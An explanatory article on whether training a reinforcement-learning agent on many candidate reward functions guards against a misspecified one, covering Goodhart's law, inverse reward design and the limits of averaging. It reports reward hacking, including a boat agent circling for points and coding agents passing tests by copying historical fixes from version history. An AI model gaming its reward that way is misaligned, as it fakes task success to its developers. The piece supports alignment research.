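# Training an AI agent on many candidate reward functions as a defence against a wrong one

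## What goes wrong with a single reward function, and what would many change?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that determines the reward. When the rule omits something the designer cares about, training still pushes the agent towards whatever the rule rewards. One proposed defence is to give the agent many candidate reward functions, any of which might be the right one, and reward it for doing acceptably on all of them.

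### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. The reward function R gives a number R(s, a) to each pair of state and action. The return of a policy is its expected total reward. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 10.

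For comparing reward functions, the handiest way to write the return is the one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues use in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022):

J(π, R) = Σ F_π(s, a) × R(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

Here F_π(s, a) is the visit frequency, the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. It captures the agent's behaviour and does not depend on R, which is the only term that represents the designer's wishes. For a given policy, the return is therefore linear in R. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and the return on the sum of two reward functions is the sum of the two returns. An agent that maximises a weighted average of its returns on many candidates is therefore still maximising the return on one reward function, the weighted average of the candidates.

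In chess, a designer can write down the reward function R exactly. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. Protecting the queen needs no separate reward, because a player does it only in order to win. For most tasks, the designer can't write down the true reward, which would express what they want, so the agent trains on a proxy reward instead. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two that affects behaviour. Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward.

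### High scores for the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In the formula, R was positive for targets and zero for progress, so the agent shifted its visits to the states that earned points.

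Coding agents can also earn reward without doing the intended task. Developers typically restore a public code repository to its state before someone fixed a known bug, then reward the agent if its repair passes hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing the tests only approximates the real objective, which is a correct fix. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models looked up the answer. On one task, a model retrieved the historical fix from the repository's version history and applied it. On another, a model copied finished code from a leftover build folder. The system's developers then deleted the history and the leftover copies.

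Such patches address only the tricks that somebody has noticed. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes how the agent then usually does almost exactly what it would have done anyway, while narrowly avoiding the one thing the patch forbids.

The error does not have to be large, either. Van Roy gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward and takes long to leave. From there it can pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to a goal with a large reward, and then it starts again. A designer who notices that the intermediate state leads to the goal might give it a small positive reward. If the goal's reward is 20, the small reward is 1 and leaving the common state takes about 100 steps, then under this proxy the policy that continues to the goal earns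 roughly 0.2 per step, while the policy that stays in the intermediate state earns 1. Under the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst result possible in this environment. Van Roy's real example is an agent that learned its reward from human choices between clips of the game Montezuma's Revenge. It stalled at the top of a ladder that is useful only for reaching a key.

Even a careful designer may be unable to find one proxy that is safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. In their example, a robot cleans three rooms that matter equally to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner is worse off. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, switching between any of the robot's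 eight possible choices of rooms never raises the score while leaving the owner worse off. But they prove that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike.

That standard is severe, because a proxy fails it by ranking even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never reach that pair. In experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), which Skalse and colleagues cite, hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A designer with an imperfect proxy may well avoid reward hacking, but has no general guarantee of doing so.

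### Goodhart's law

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, as in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong separates a mild version of the problem, in which the proxy merely differs from the goal, from a bad one, in which maximising the proxy serves the goal worse than some unambitious default would have. Armstrong's example is a nail factory that measures success by the number of straight pieces of metal. As its owner gains control of the world's metal production, the number of pieces rises and the number of actual nails falls.

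Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The basketball examples come from Garrabrant's earlier forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

- Regressional: picking the highest proxy score also picks out whatever error inflated that score, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the world may work differently from the cases in which anyone observed the correlation, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
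- Causal: pushing up the proxy by a route that does not run through the goal leaves the goal where it was, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims learns which proxy is in use and games it, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

The lagoon example is probably closest to an extremal failure. When people play CoastRunners normally, points and progress go together, but the agent's play was outside that normal range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a causal failure in language models. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, a learned reward may come to favour length, and training then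 produces longer answers that are no better.

A second proxy should help with some of this. Garrabrant suggests that if two proxies have independent errors, one can be used to guide the choice and the other to estimate the value of that choice accurately. Reward functions that agree in ordinary cases may also disagree in strange ones, which gives a warning that a single proxy cannot. Manheim and Garrabrant are less encouraging. They analyse a single metric for simplicity, but remark in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics.

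### The proposal, and two ways to read it

The defence has three steps.

1. Build a family of candidate reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, ideally wide enough to include the true reward or something close to it.
2. Make the agent take all of them into account.
3. Reward it for behaviour that does acceptably across the family, even where some other behaviour would be better under one member.

Suppose the designers of the boat agent had used three candidate reward functions: the game's points, distance covered along the course, and avoidance of collisions. Circling the lagoon scores highest on points but near the bottom on the other two. Racing to the finish scores slightly lower on points, very well on distance and tolerably on collisions. Most sensible ways of combining the three scores would favour racing, even if the designers had not foreseen the circling. But if the three candidates had only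 assigned different point values to the same targets, circling might have won on all three.

People who have proposed versions of this idea have meant different things by the second step. On the scoring reading, a fixed set of candidates scores the agent's behaviour. Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley propose this in *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, an application on the funding site Manifund. Several practitioners each write a reward function for the same task, the agent receives a separate reward from each function, and a rule combines its scores into the single quantity it maximises. Their example is maximin, which maximises the agent's lowest score across the candidates.

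On the belief reading, the agent believes that one candidate reward function is right but is unsure which. Armstrong wants an agent that does not maximise a narrow proxy, and whose uncertainty is wide enough to include at least one decent candidate. The agent can then ask a person or watch what people do, and give less probability to candidates that fit the evidence badly. On the scoring reading, nothing the agent observes changes the panel of candidates.

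The two readings give the same behaviour when an agent with a fixed belief maximises its expected return and a scoring agent uses the mean as its combining rule. Both then maximise the probability-weighted mean of their returns on the candidates. The readings give different behaviour once the agent can learn about its reward or the designer picks a different rule.

### How this differs from ordinary multi-objective learning

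Most of the methods for the scoring reading come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, an established field that Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) survey in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The environment gives the agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and a utility function converts the vector of returns into a single number. If nobody can specify the utility function beforehand, the algorithm can learn a set of policies for different trade-offs, and people can choose among them later.

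In that field, somebody wants every objective to be met. Typical objectives are performance and safety, or the accuracy, relevance and completeness of a language model's answers, and doing worse on any of them is a real loss. In a family of candidate reward functions, most members may be wrong. A poor score on a wrong candidate does the designer no harm, but the agent isn't told which candidates are wrong, so it gives up some of what the designer wants in order to satisfy rules that nobody intended.

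Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that classical multi-objective work treats its objectives as legitimate quantities to trade off. They instead judge success against an unknown true reward, and note that Pareto optimality is then not sufficient. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Circling the lagoon is therefore Pareto optimal if no policy earns more points and none that earns as many does better on another objective.

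The same paper suggests that more rewards are not always safer. Li and colleagues trained language models to be correct and brief, both of which developers might reasonably want. When the two rewards were simply added together, a small model answered a question about remainders in eight tokens (word fragments) and got it wrong. Trained on correctness alone, it reasoned to the right answer in 205 tokens. A larger model solved 0.220 of problems in at least one of four attempts when trained on the plain sum, and 0.581 when brevity earned credit only alongside a correct answer. Brevity is easier to achieve than correctness, so the sum pulled training towards brevity. These rewards were a main goal and an extra, rather than rival guesses at one goal, but training on many candidates could plausibly favour an easy one over a hard one in the same way.

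A weighted average of several reward functions is equivalent to a single reward function, because return is linear in reward. A reader commenting on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, made the broader objection that combining rewards still gives one objective, only a more complicated one. But rules other than averaging behave differently when the designer applies them to whole returns, which is where Vamplew and colleagues say the utility function belongs. Suppose one candidate gives a point for each step in the left-hand room and another gives a point for each step in the right-hand room. Over ten steps, an agent that divides its time equally scores five on both, so its worst score is five. Taking the lower of the two rewards at every step would instead give a total of zero whatever the agent did. No ordinary reward function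 reproduces the first calculation, although it still gives the agent a single number to maximise.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal has no founding text. Its oldest source, by decades, is robust optimisation, a branch of operations research in which planners choose the option that does best in the worst of a set of cases. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treated the reward a designer writes only as evidence about the one the designer meant. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of learned reward functions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this technique among the remedies for uncertain rewards, and by 2024 other researchers were using ensembles to counter reward hacking in language models.

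Vamplew and co-authors argued in 2018 that aligning an AI system with human wishes is inherently a multi-objective problem, and in 2021 Smith and colleagues added that each objective can guard against pursuing the others too far. In forum posts in 2019, Armstrong argued for uncertainty as an answer to Goodhart's law. *When Goodharting is optimal*, from December of that year, set out the conditions under which a mixture of candidate reward functions still produces single-minded behaviour. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) considered what to do when two learned rewards conflict, and had the agent fall back on a broader range of possible rewards. Work on side effects, from about 2018 onwards, approached similar problems differently, by penalising an agent for changes that its task did not require.

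## Where do the candidate objectives come from, and must the right one be among them?

A designer who could write down the true reward would not need a family of candidates, so the candidates must come from something else. Researchers have proposed building families from a single flawed reward, rewards that several people write separately, two pieces of evidence that conflict, or training data that fits more than one rule. None of these methods guarantees that the true reward is in the family, an assumption called realizability.

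### One written reward as evidence

Designers usually check a reward function by training an agent on it and looking at the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is reliable evidence of what its designer wants only in the environments where the designer tried it. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava when it meets some. But a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on her map, so a robot that knows which map she used should treat both functions as candidates for what she wants.

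The formal version is a model of how designers make mistakes:

P(R̃ | R*) ∝ exp(β × J(π̃, R*))

R* is a candidate for the true reward, R̃ is the proxy that the designer wrote, and π̃ is the policy that an agent would learn from R̃ in the training environment. J(π̃, R*) is the return of that policy under R*. In this formula, the designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour, as measured by R*. β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and when β is large the designer almost always picks one of the best.

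Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the probability of each candidate:

P(R* | R̃) ∝ P(R*) × exp(β × J(π̃, R*)) / Z(R*)

P(R*) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the proxy. Z(R*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer might have written. Without Z(R*), a candidate could look likely just because it gives high rewards to everything.

Two candidates might differ only in the reward they give lava, 0 in one and −10 in the other. No policy can visit lava on Alice's map, so every policy there earns the same return under both. J and Z are the same for both, and the robot's odds between them don't change. But a candidate that favours grass loses probability, because Alice's proxy steers the robot away from grass. The family therefore still varies widely in the rewards that the training map could not test, and less in the rest.

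Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies. The second treats the behaviour the proxy produces in training as if it were β demonstrations, and infers a reward from them.

They tested the method in small gridworlds where lava made up 5 per cent of the test map. The robot drew a sample of candidates and planned for whichever was worst, and it ran into lava much less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. When two sensors that had agreed during training disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one and like a target to the other, the robot went to a target that both recognised. In the hardest tests, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava well when Alice's proxy was a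 linear function of those numbers. It did much worse when her proxy scored the output of a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. That output is not a linear function of the raw numbers, so it was harder to infer a linear reward that matched the proxy's behaviour while also working out how uncertain that reward was.

This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. The model also assumes that the designer's errors are random, with no systematic bias. Later work has tried to narrow the family of candidate rewards by asking the designer for more information. In active inverse reward design, the agent picks a small set of reward functions that should be especially informative to compare, and the designer chooses the one that leads to the best behaviour. He and Dragan (2021) look for environments in which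 the current reward would cause the wrong behaviour, so that the designer can see the problem and revise the reward.

### Several authors for one task

In their Manifund proposal, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley suggested having several practitioners each write a reward. They modelled this on software experiments at NASA in the late 1980s, which used several independent specifications and programs for one task. They argue that if people write their rewards independently, their errors should be largely uncorrelated, and a suitable combination should guide the agent towards what everybody meant. They planned to train one agent on all the rewards together and a separate agent on each person's reward, then compare the agents by a true reward that they never see. In a second stage, they would collect rewards for a harder task from about 100 paid online participants.

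The project does not seem to have gone ahead. Vamplew's Manifund profile shows a zero balance and no pending offers, the application page lists no results, and there is no sign of a publication. The team had received US$83,000 through the charitable initiative Founders Pledge in February 2024, but Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024) describes the grant as support for multi-objective safety research in general. For now, the best evidence on whether separate authors make separate mistakes comes from older experiments.

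The applicants meant to start with data from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

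Even so, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant's function gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this function was to stand at the water and drink for ever, which earns 0.3 at most steps, even though the function's ranking of the four situations looks sensible.

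So even people who know the field often misspecify rewards, which is a good reason to want a defence. Whether a panel of them would provide one depends on how their errors coincide. The applicants name strongly correlated errors as one of their two main risks, but call them very unlikely given this same study.

The classic test of that assumption comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million tests after it had passed 200 acceptance tests. Six programs never failed, and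 the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the million tests. Given those failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their errors had been independent, but this happened on 1,255.

The shared mistakes were subtle, and they occurred at both universities. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer calculated the angle they form and allowed for 0 degrees but forgot 180. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson offer one explanation, which is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without speaking to each other.

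Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, also called the independence assumption problematic. They argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify it for software that must almost never fail.

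Redundancy can still be useful. No test caused more than eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson also tested only one application, and they claim only that several versions of a program may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts.

A panel drawn from the reward-writing study would have no such margin. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners, so the majority was wrong on the harder layout. The failures were concentrated there, much as the programmers' were on the harder tests. They also had a common cause. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants set their numbers by ranking how good each situation was, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over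 time. A second participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, where the first had given 0.3. Any weighted average of those two functions still rewards the agent for waiting at the water.

Even if their errors were independent, three authors who each had a 53 per cent chance of being wrong would have a wrong majority about 55 per cent of the time. The experiment would still be worth running, because the rewards could be combined without a vote, and rewards that are wrong in different directions might correct each other. But the data it was going to use give little support to the claim that correlated errors are very unlikely.

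People tune a reward function to the learning algorithm they are using. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded another that did considerably better with at least one standard learning algorithm. This complicates combining their rewards, because a combined agent would train on all of them with one algorithm that most of the participants had not used.

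Vamplew and his co-applicants also want to try having language models write the candidate reward functions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because machine-written code is cheap, and reward functions are short programs. Early evidence on the quality of machine-written reward functions is discouraging. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write reward functions for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They used each function to rank 500 trajectories (records of what an agent did) and measured how closely the ranking matched that of the true reward. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better result than giving it no description.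 One model could supply many candidates, but they would probably not be independent of one another.

### Two sources that disagree

Sometimes a designer has two candidate rewards because two methods of finding out what a person wants gave different answers. For example, someone may say they want avocado toast but almost always choose cake. The standard Bayesian step is to multiply the probabilities from the two sources, but this can go badly wrong when the sources strongly favour different answers. Suppose that, based on what the person says, the probabilities are 94.9 per cent for toast, 5 per cent for pasta and 0.1 per cent for cake, and that their past choices give the same figures with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying and rescaling makes pasta the favourite at 57 per cent, although each source gave it only 5 per cent.

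At least one of the two methods must have rested on a bad assumption. To build the broader family that the agent then falls back on, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a method called multitask inverse reward design:

1. Simulate one agent that follows the first reward and another that follows the second.
2. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1, and collect a set of trajectories in which roughly that share comes from the first agent and the rest from the second.
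3. Infer a single reward function that would explain the whole mixed set.
4. Repeat with new values of b, and keep all the inferred rewards as the family.

Every reward in the resulting family leads to behaviour that is a weighted mixture of what the two simulated agents do. Since return is linear, the true return of that behaviour lies between the true returns of the two agents, so it is never lower than that of the worse agent. This is reassuring if one of the original rewards was decent and the other tolerable, but it offers no protection if both were disastrous.

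The mixture can also leave out sensible compromises. In another of their examples, an assistant is booking a flight and can choose between $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. The traveller asked for the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. Someone who minds a dollar and an hour equally would take the $2 flight, and someone who would pay $2 to save an hour would take the $6 one. The mixture includes neither of these preferences, because it contains only "cheapest" and "shortest". Adding the two reward functions together doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant would then book the $2 flight without asking. A wider variant of the method chooses the weight on each feature separately, from either the request or the past purchases, so its candidates include a traveller who minds dollars and hours equally.

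But a wider family gives the agent less guidance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this in a cooking gridworld with rewards from two sources. One gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both need dough, but making dough uses up the flour needed for pasta. The agent tries not to lose options that are valuable under some candidate reward. With the narrower family it makes dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. With the wider family it leaves the flour alone, in case the person wanted only pasta. Either choice could be correct. Where the two sources recommend the same thing, the narrower family contains no alternative, even if that thing is undesirable.

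### Several rewards that fit the same data

Several rewards can also fit the same training data. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which during training is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore explain the agent's experience equally well, and nothing in training reveals the ambiguity. When experimenters move the coin, trained agents tend to ignore it and run to the right.

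To build a family, the learner would have to produce both. This is easy for a person who already knows about coins and harder for an algorithm that must work in general. A classifier that has to tell huskies from lions, for example, may learn only to tell white from brown, or snow from grassland. One approach is to supply many unlabelled images as well, let the system work out which features vary in them, and then train separate classifiers that rely on different features. The hope is that one will use colour, another landscape and another the animal. Nobody has a general definition of when two explanations are different enough to count separately. Without one, a large family could consist of small variations on "go right" that all ignore the coin.

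With a suitable set of features, the candidates can be every reward function that agrees with the evidence so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this in one version of their method. Instead of writing a finished reward function, language models propose the features, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown. A person or a model then compares imagined outcomes, such as a long strict lockdown with few critical cases and a looser one with more. The method keeps every set of feature weights consistent with all the answers. For a new pair of outcomes, it finds the largest and smallest difference in score that the remaining weights allow. If one is positive and the other negative, some candidates rank the two outcomes differently. The next comparison uses the pair with the widest gap between the two differences. The resulting reward functions matched the true reward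 better than the ones a language model wrote directly.

These questions can only separate rewards that the features can express. An agent trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to make people happy, or to produce more such videos for itself to watch. If the candidate rewards don't include making people happy, no choice of questions will identify it as the goal.

### When no candidate is right

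The lava robot shows how a family of candidates can exclude the true reward. Its candidates are all linear in the features of a cell, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if those features were the red, green and blue values of the cell's colour. On their maps, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. In pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so every linear reward must give the target the sum of its scores for lava and grass. A reward that penalises both lava and grass must therefore penalise the target too. Even if the robot considered infinitely many of these candidates, none would be acceptable to Alice.

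An agent that tries to do acceptably on every candidate can still do well enough when the true reward is only close to those on the list. Suppose the true reward is not on the list but is a weighted average of rewards that are. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's true return is the same weighted average of its returns on the candidates and cannot fall below the lowest of them. An agent that gets at least 5 on every candidate therefore gets at least 5 on the true reward. If the true reward differs from such an average by at most ε in every state, the guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 1 when ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9.

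The requirement that a candidate be close to the true reward in every state is hard to meet. A candidate that matches the true reward everywhere except on lava fails it, and large differences are most likely in states that nobody thought about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did find that their robot avoided dangers more reliably when it judged each step separately by the worst candidate, meaning the one that gave the lowest reward, than when it judged a whole route by the worst candidate for that route. Their explanation is that the first approach needs only some candidate in the sample that penalises lava, while the second needs a single candidate that has the worst case right for every kind of terrain.

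An agent that learns which candidate is right depends more heavily on realizability. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that Bayesian methods often need at least one correct hypothesis for their strongest guarantees, and that without one an agent's beliefs may never settle. For example, a household robot might have two candidates, one in which the owner prefers tea and chooses it two mornings in three, and one in which the owner prefers coffee and chooses it just as often. The real owner has no preference and picks at random. Each cup of tea doubles the odds on the first candidate and each cup of coffee halves them. If the robot starts with even odds, a surplus of ten teas brings them to 1,024 to 1 that the owner prefers tea. Random choice will eventually produce such a surplus, and later an equal surplus of coffee, so the robot keeps switching between near-certainty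 that the owner prefers tea and near-certainty that they prefer coffee.

Nor does Demski think that designers can avoid this by listing enough hypotheses. The agent is a small part of the world, and the world is more complicated than any set of possibilities the agent can write out. It is also doubtful that people have a "true" utility function for the family to include. (Demski has separate doubts about averaging over a family, even one that contains the truth.)

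Armstrong replied in the comments, agreeing that realizability is necessary but arguing that it can be guaranteed by construction. Armstrong defines what a person wants as the output of a procedure. The designer chooses "normative assumptions", which determine how each observation of the person should change the estimate of their values. Whatever the procedure produces from the observations is correct by definition, so a large enough set of possibilities must include it. Armstrong added that the agent need not foresee every future problem, as long as its values would lead it to recognise a problem when one arose. Demski was partly persuaded, but still expected a procedure to be more robust if it were designed on the assumption that no hypothesis is exactly right, since in practice the set may not be large enough.

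Armstrong's definition answers the technical objection, but it moves the risk to the normative assumptions. If a habit that someone regrets counts as a value under those assumptions, the agent can converge perfectly on the procedure's output and still serve that person badly. Some such assumptions are unavoidable. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that no kind of data shows a reward function directly, so every method of learning one has to assume something about how the data relate to it.

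A large family of reward functions may also contain only dangerous ones. Suppose a designer builds a reward function with 100 adjustable parameters and a sophisticated system for choosing among the settings. If every setting would lead a capable agent to harmful behaviour, neither the selection system nor an attempt to do acceptably on all the settings would help.

Adjustable parameters in a reward function are useful if some of their settings are good. People's basic drives, for example, vary in strength, and most people do well enough unless a drive is extremely strong or weak. Nobody could work out the healthy range from first principles, so a designer setting similar parameters would need trial and error. But trial and error can find a good setting only if the candidates include one, and a setting that does well in tests may still fail in conditions the tests left out.

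## Does averaging over the candidates stop narrow optimisation?

The simplest way to use a family of candidates is to weight each one, usually by the probability that it is the true reward, and have the agent maximise the weighted average of its returns under them. This follows the decision-theoretic rule for acting when unsure what is valuable, and every candidate with a positive weight contributes to the average. But the average is itself a reward function, so the agent still pursues a single target as hard as it can.

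### Why the average is a single reward function

Give each candidate Rᵢ a weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. Let R̄ be the reward function that gives each state-action pair the weighted average of its rewards, Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ(s, a). Three steps show that an agent maximising its average return is maximising its return on R̄:

1. The agent maximises Σ wᵢ × J(π, Rᵢ), summed over the candidates.
2. Each return is a sum of visit frequencies times rewards, so this equals Σ wᵢ × [Σ F_π(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a)].
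3. The visit frequencies depend on the policy and are the same for every candidate, so the two sums can change places. The result is Σ F_π(s, a) × [Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ(s, a)]. The part in brackets is R̄(s, a), so the whole expression is J(π, R̄).

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) describes a program that watches an expert act and infers a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states, the policy with the highest expected return over that distribution is the best policy for the mean reward. This replaces a seemingly difficult search with the ordinary problem of optimising for a single reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result to continuous states and to any distribution over reward functions, as long as returns are bounded.

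The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed and that the environment works the same way whichever candidate is right. An agent that can learn more about its reward may behave differently. An agent whose uncertainty never goes away has a different target, but optimises it just as narrowly as an agent with no uncertainty would optimise its own.

Averaging also discards all information about how far the candidates disagree. Suppose that two equally likely candidates assign lava rewards of 0 and −10. An agent that averages them treats lava as having a reward of −5, and drives through it whenever the short cut increases its other rewards by more than 5. It would do the same if the candidates assigned lava 90 and −100.

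A small example shows when averaging leads to a compromise. An agent has three candidate reward functions and can follow one of three plans. Candidate 1 has weight w, and the other two split the remaining weight equally.

| Plan | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −10 | 12 | 12 | 12 − 22w |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N | 10 | −3 | −3 | 13w − 3 |

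Plan Y is acceptable whichever candidate is right, but the agent chooses it only when w is between 0.364 and 0.538. It picks X below that range and N above it. With equal weights of one third, X averages 4.67 and Y averages 4, so the agent picks X, which is a disaster if candidate 1 is the true reward.

If Y scored 2.5 on every candidate, the agent would not choose it at any value of w, because X and N both average 2.57 at w = 0.429, and at any other weight one of them averages more. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that chose X with probability 0.37 and N with probability 0.63 would have an expected score of 2.57 on every candidate, which is more than 2.5. But whichever of the two it chose would score below zero on at least one candidate, which Y would never do.

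### The robot, the baby and the vases

Armstrong argued for uncertainty using the example of a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag. The robot loses 1 point for every turn it spends away from the flag, so it takes the direct route and runs over a baby. The designer adds a penalty of 100 points for running over the baby. The robot then avoids the baby but smashes some vases, which the designer also valued but forgot to mention.

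Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as an example of the things people value, much as a program learning to recognise dogs treats its training photographs as examples of a wider category. From objects that people have labelled by hand, the robot estimates that people value about one object in six and that it should lose 10 points for running over a valued one. It then meets six types of object that nobody has labelled. Its best route loses nine points for time and runs over two objects, each with a one in six chance of losing it another 10 points, so the expected score is −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.33.

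This robot behaves much better, but it still maximises a single reward function. Because it averages over the candidates, it acts exactly as if every unlabelled object carried a known penalty of 1.67. It will use one extra turn to avoid an object, but not two. The uncertainty helped by replacing a badly wrong penalty of zero with one that is roughly right.

The estimate of one in six may be too low, since people are better at noticing afterwards that something mattered than at listing in advance what does. In Armstrong's example, the designers first tell the robot they value one object in twelve. After some breakages they say one in nine, and after repeated reminders that they underestimate, one in six. The real figure is one in three, which the robot infers from the pattern in their corrections. Using that figure doubles the penalty to 3.33 and makes a detour of three turns worthwhile.

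The robot can make this correction because its designers knew which quantity they were unsure about. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked what would happen if the designers had left something out, for example by being certain that some kind of computation had no value when it was very bad. If an agent is certain that an outcome has a value of 0, averaging leaves that value at 0. Armstrong answered that this part of the proposal was still aspirational and underdeveloped.

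### When the errors cancel

Uncertainty about the reward sometimes has no effect on the agent's behaviour. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown error, and supposes that every possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors then average to zero, however large they are, so the averaged reward equals the proxy and the agent maximises it just as it would if the proxy were known to be correct.

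Armstrong's solution uses the fact that errors in a proxy are usually lopsided. In the nail factory, the error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces of metal. Reversing this error gives a "true reward" of twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. A designer who expects the usual kind of Goodhart failure can rule out such candidates by telling the agent that maximising the proxy scores worse on the true reward than some default policy does.

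This condition is strong when the agent is powerful. Suppose the default policy makes 100 pieces of metal and the proxy-maximising policy makes a million. For the default to be truly better, the proxy must overrate the other policy, relative to the default, by more than 999,900. Every remaining candidate meets this condition, so their average does too, and the agent prefers the default to making a million pieces.

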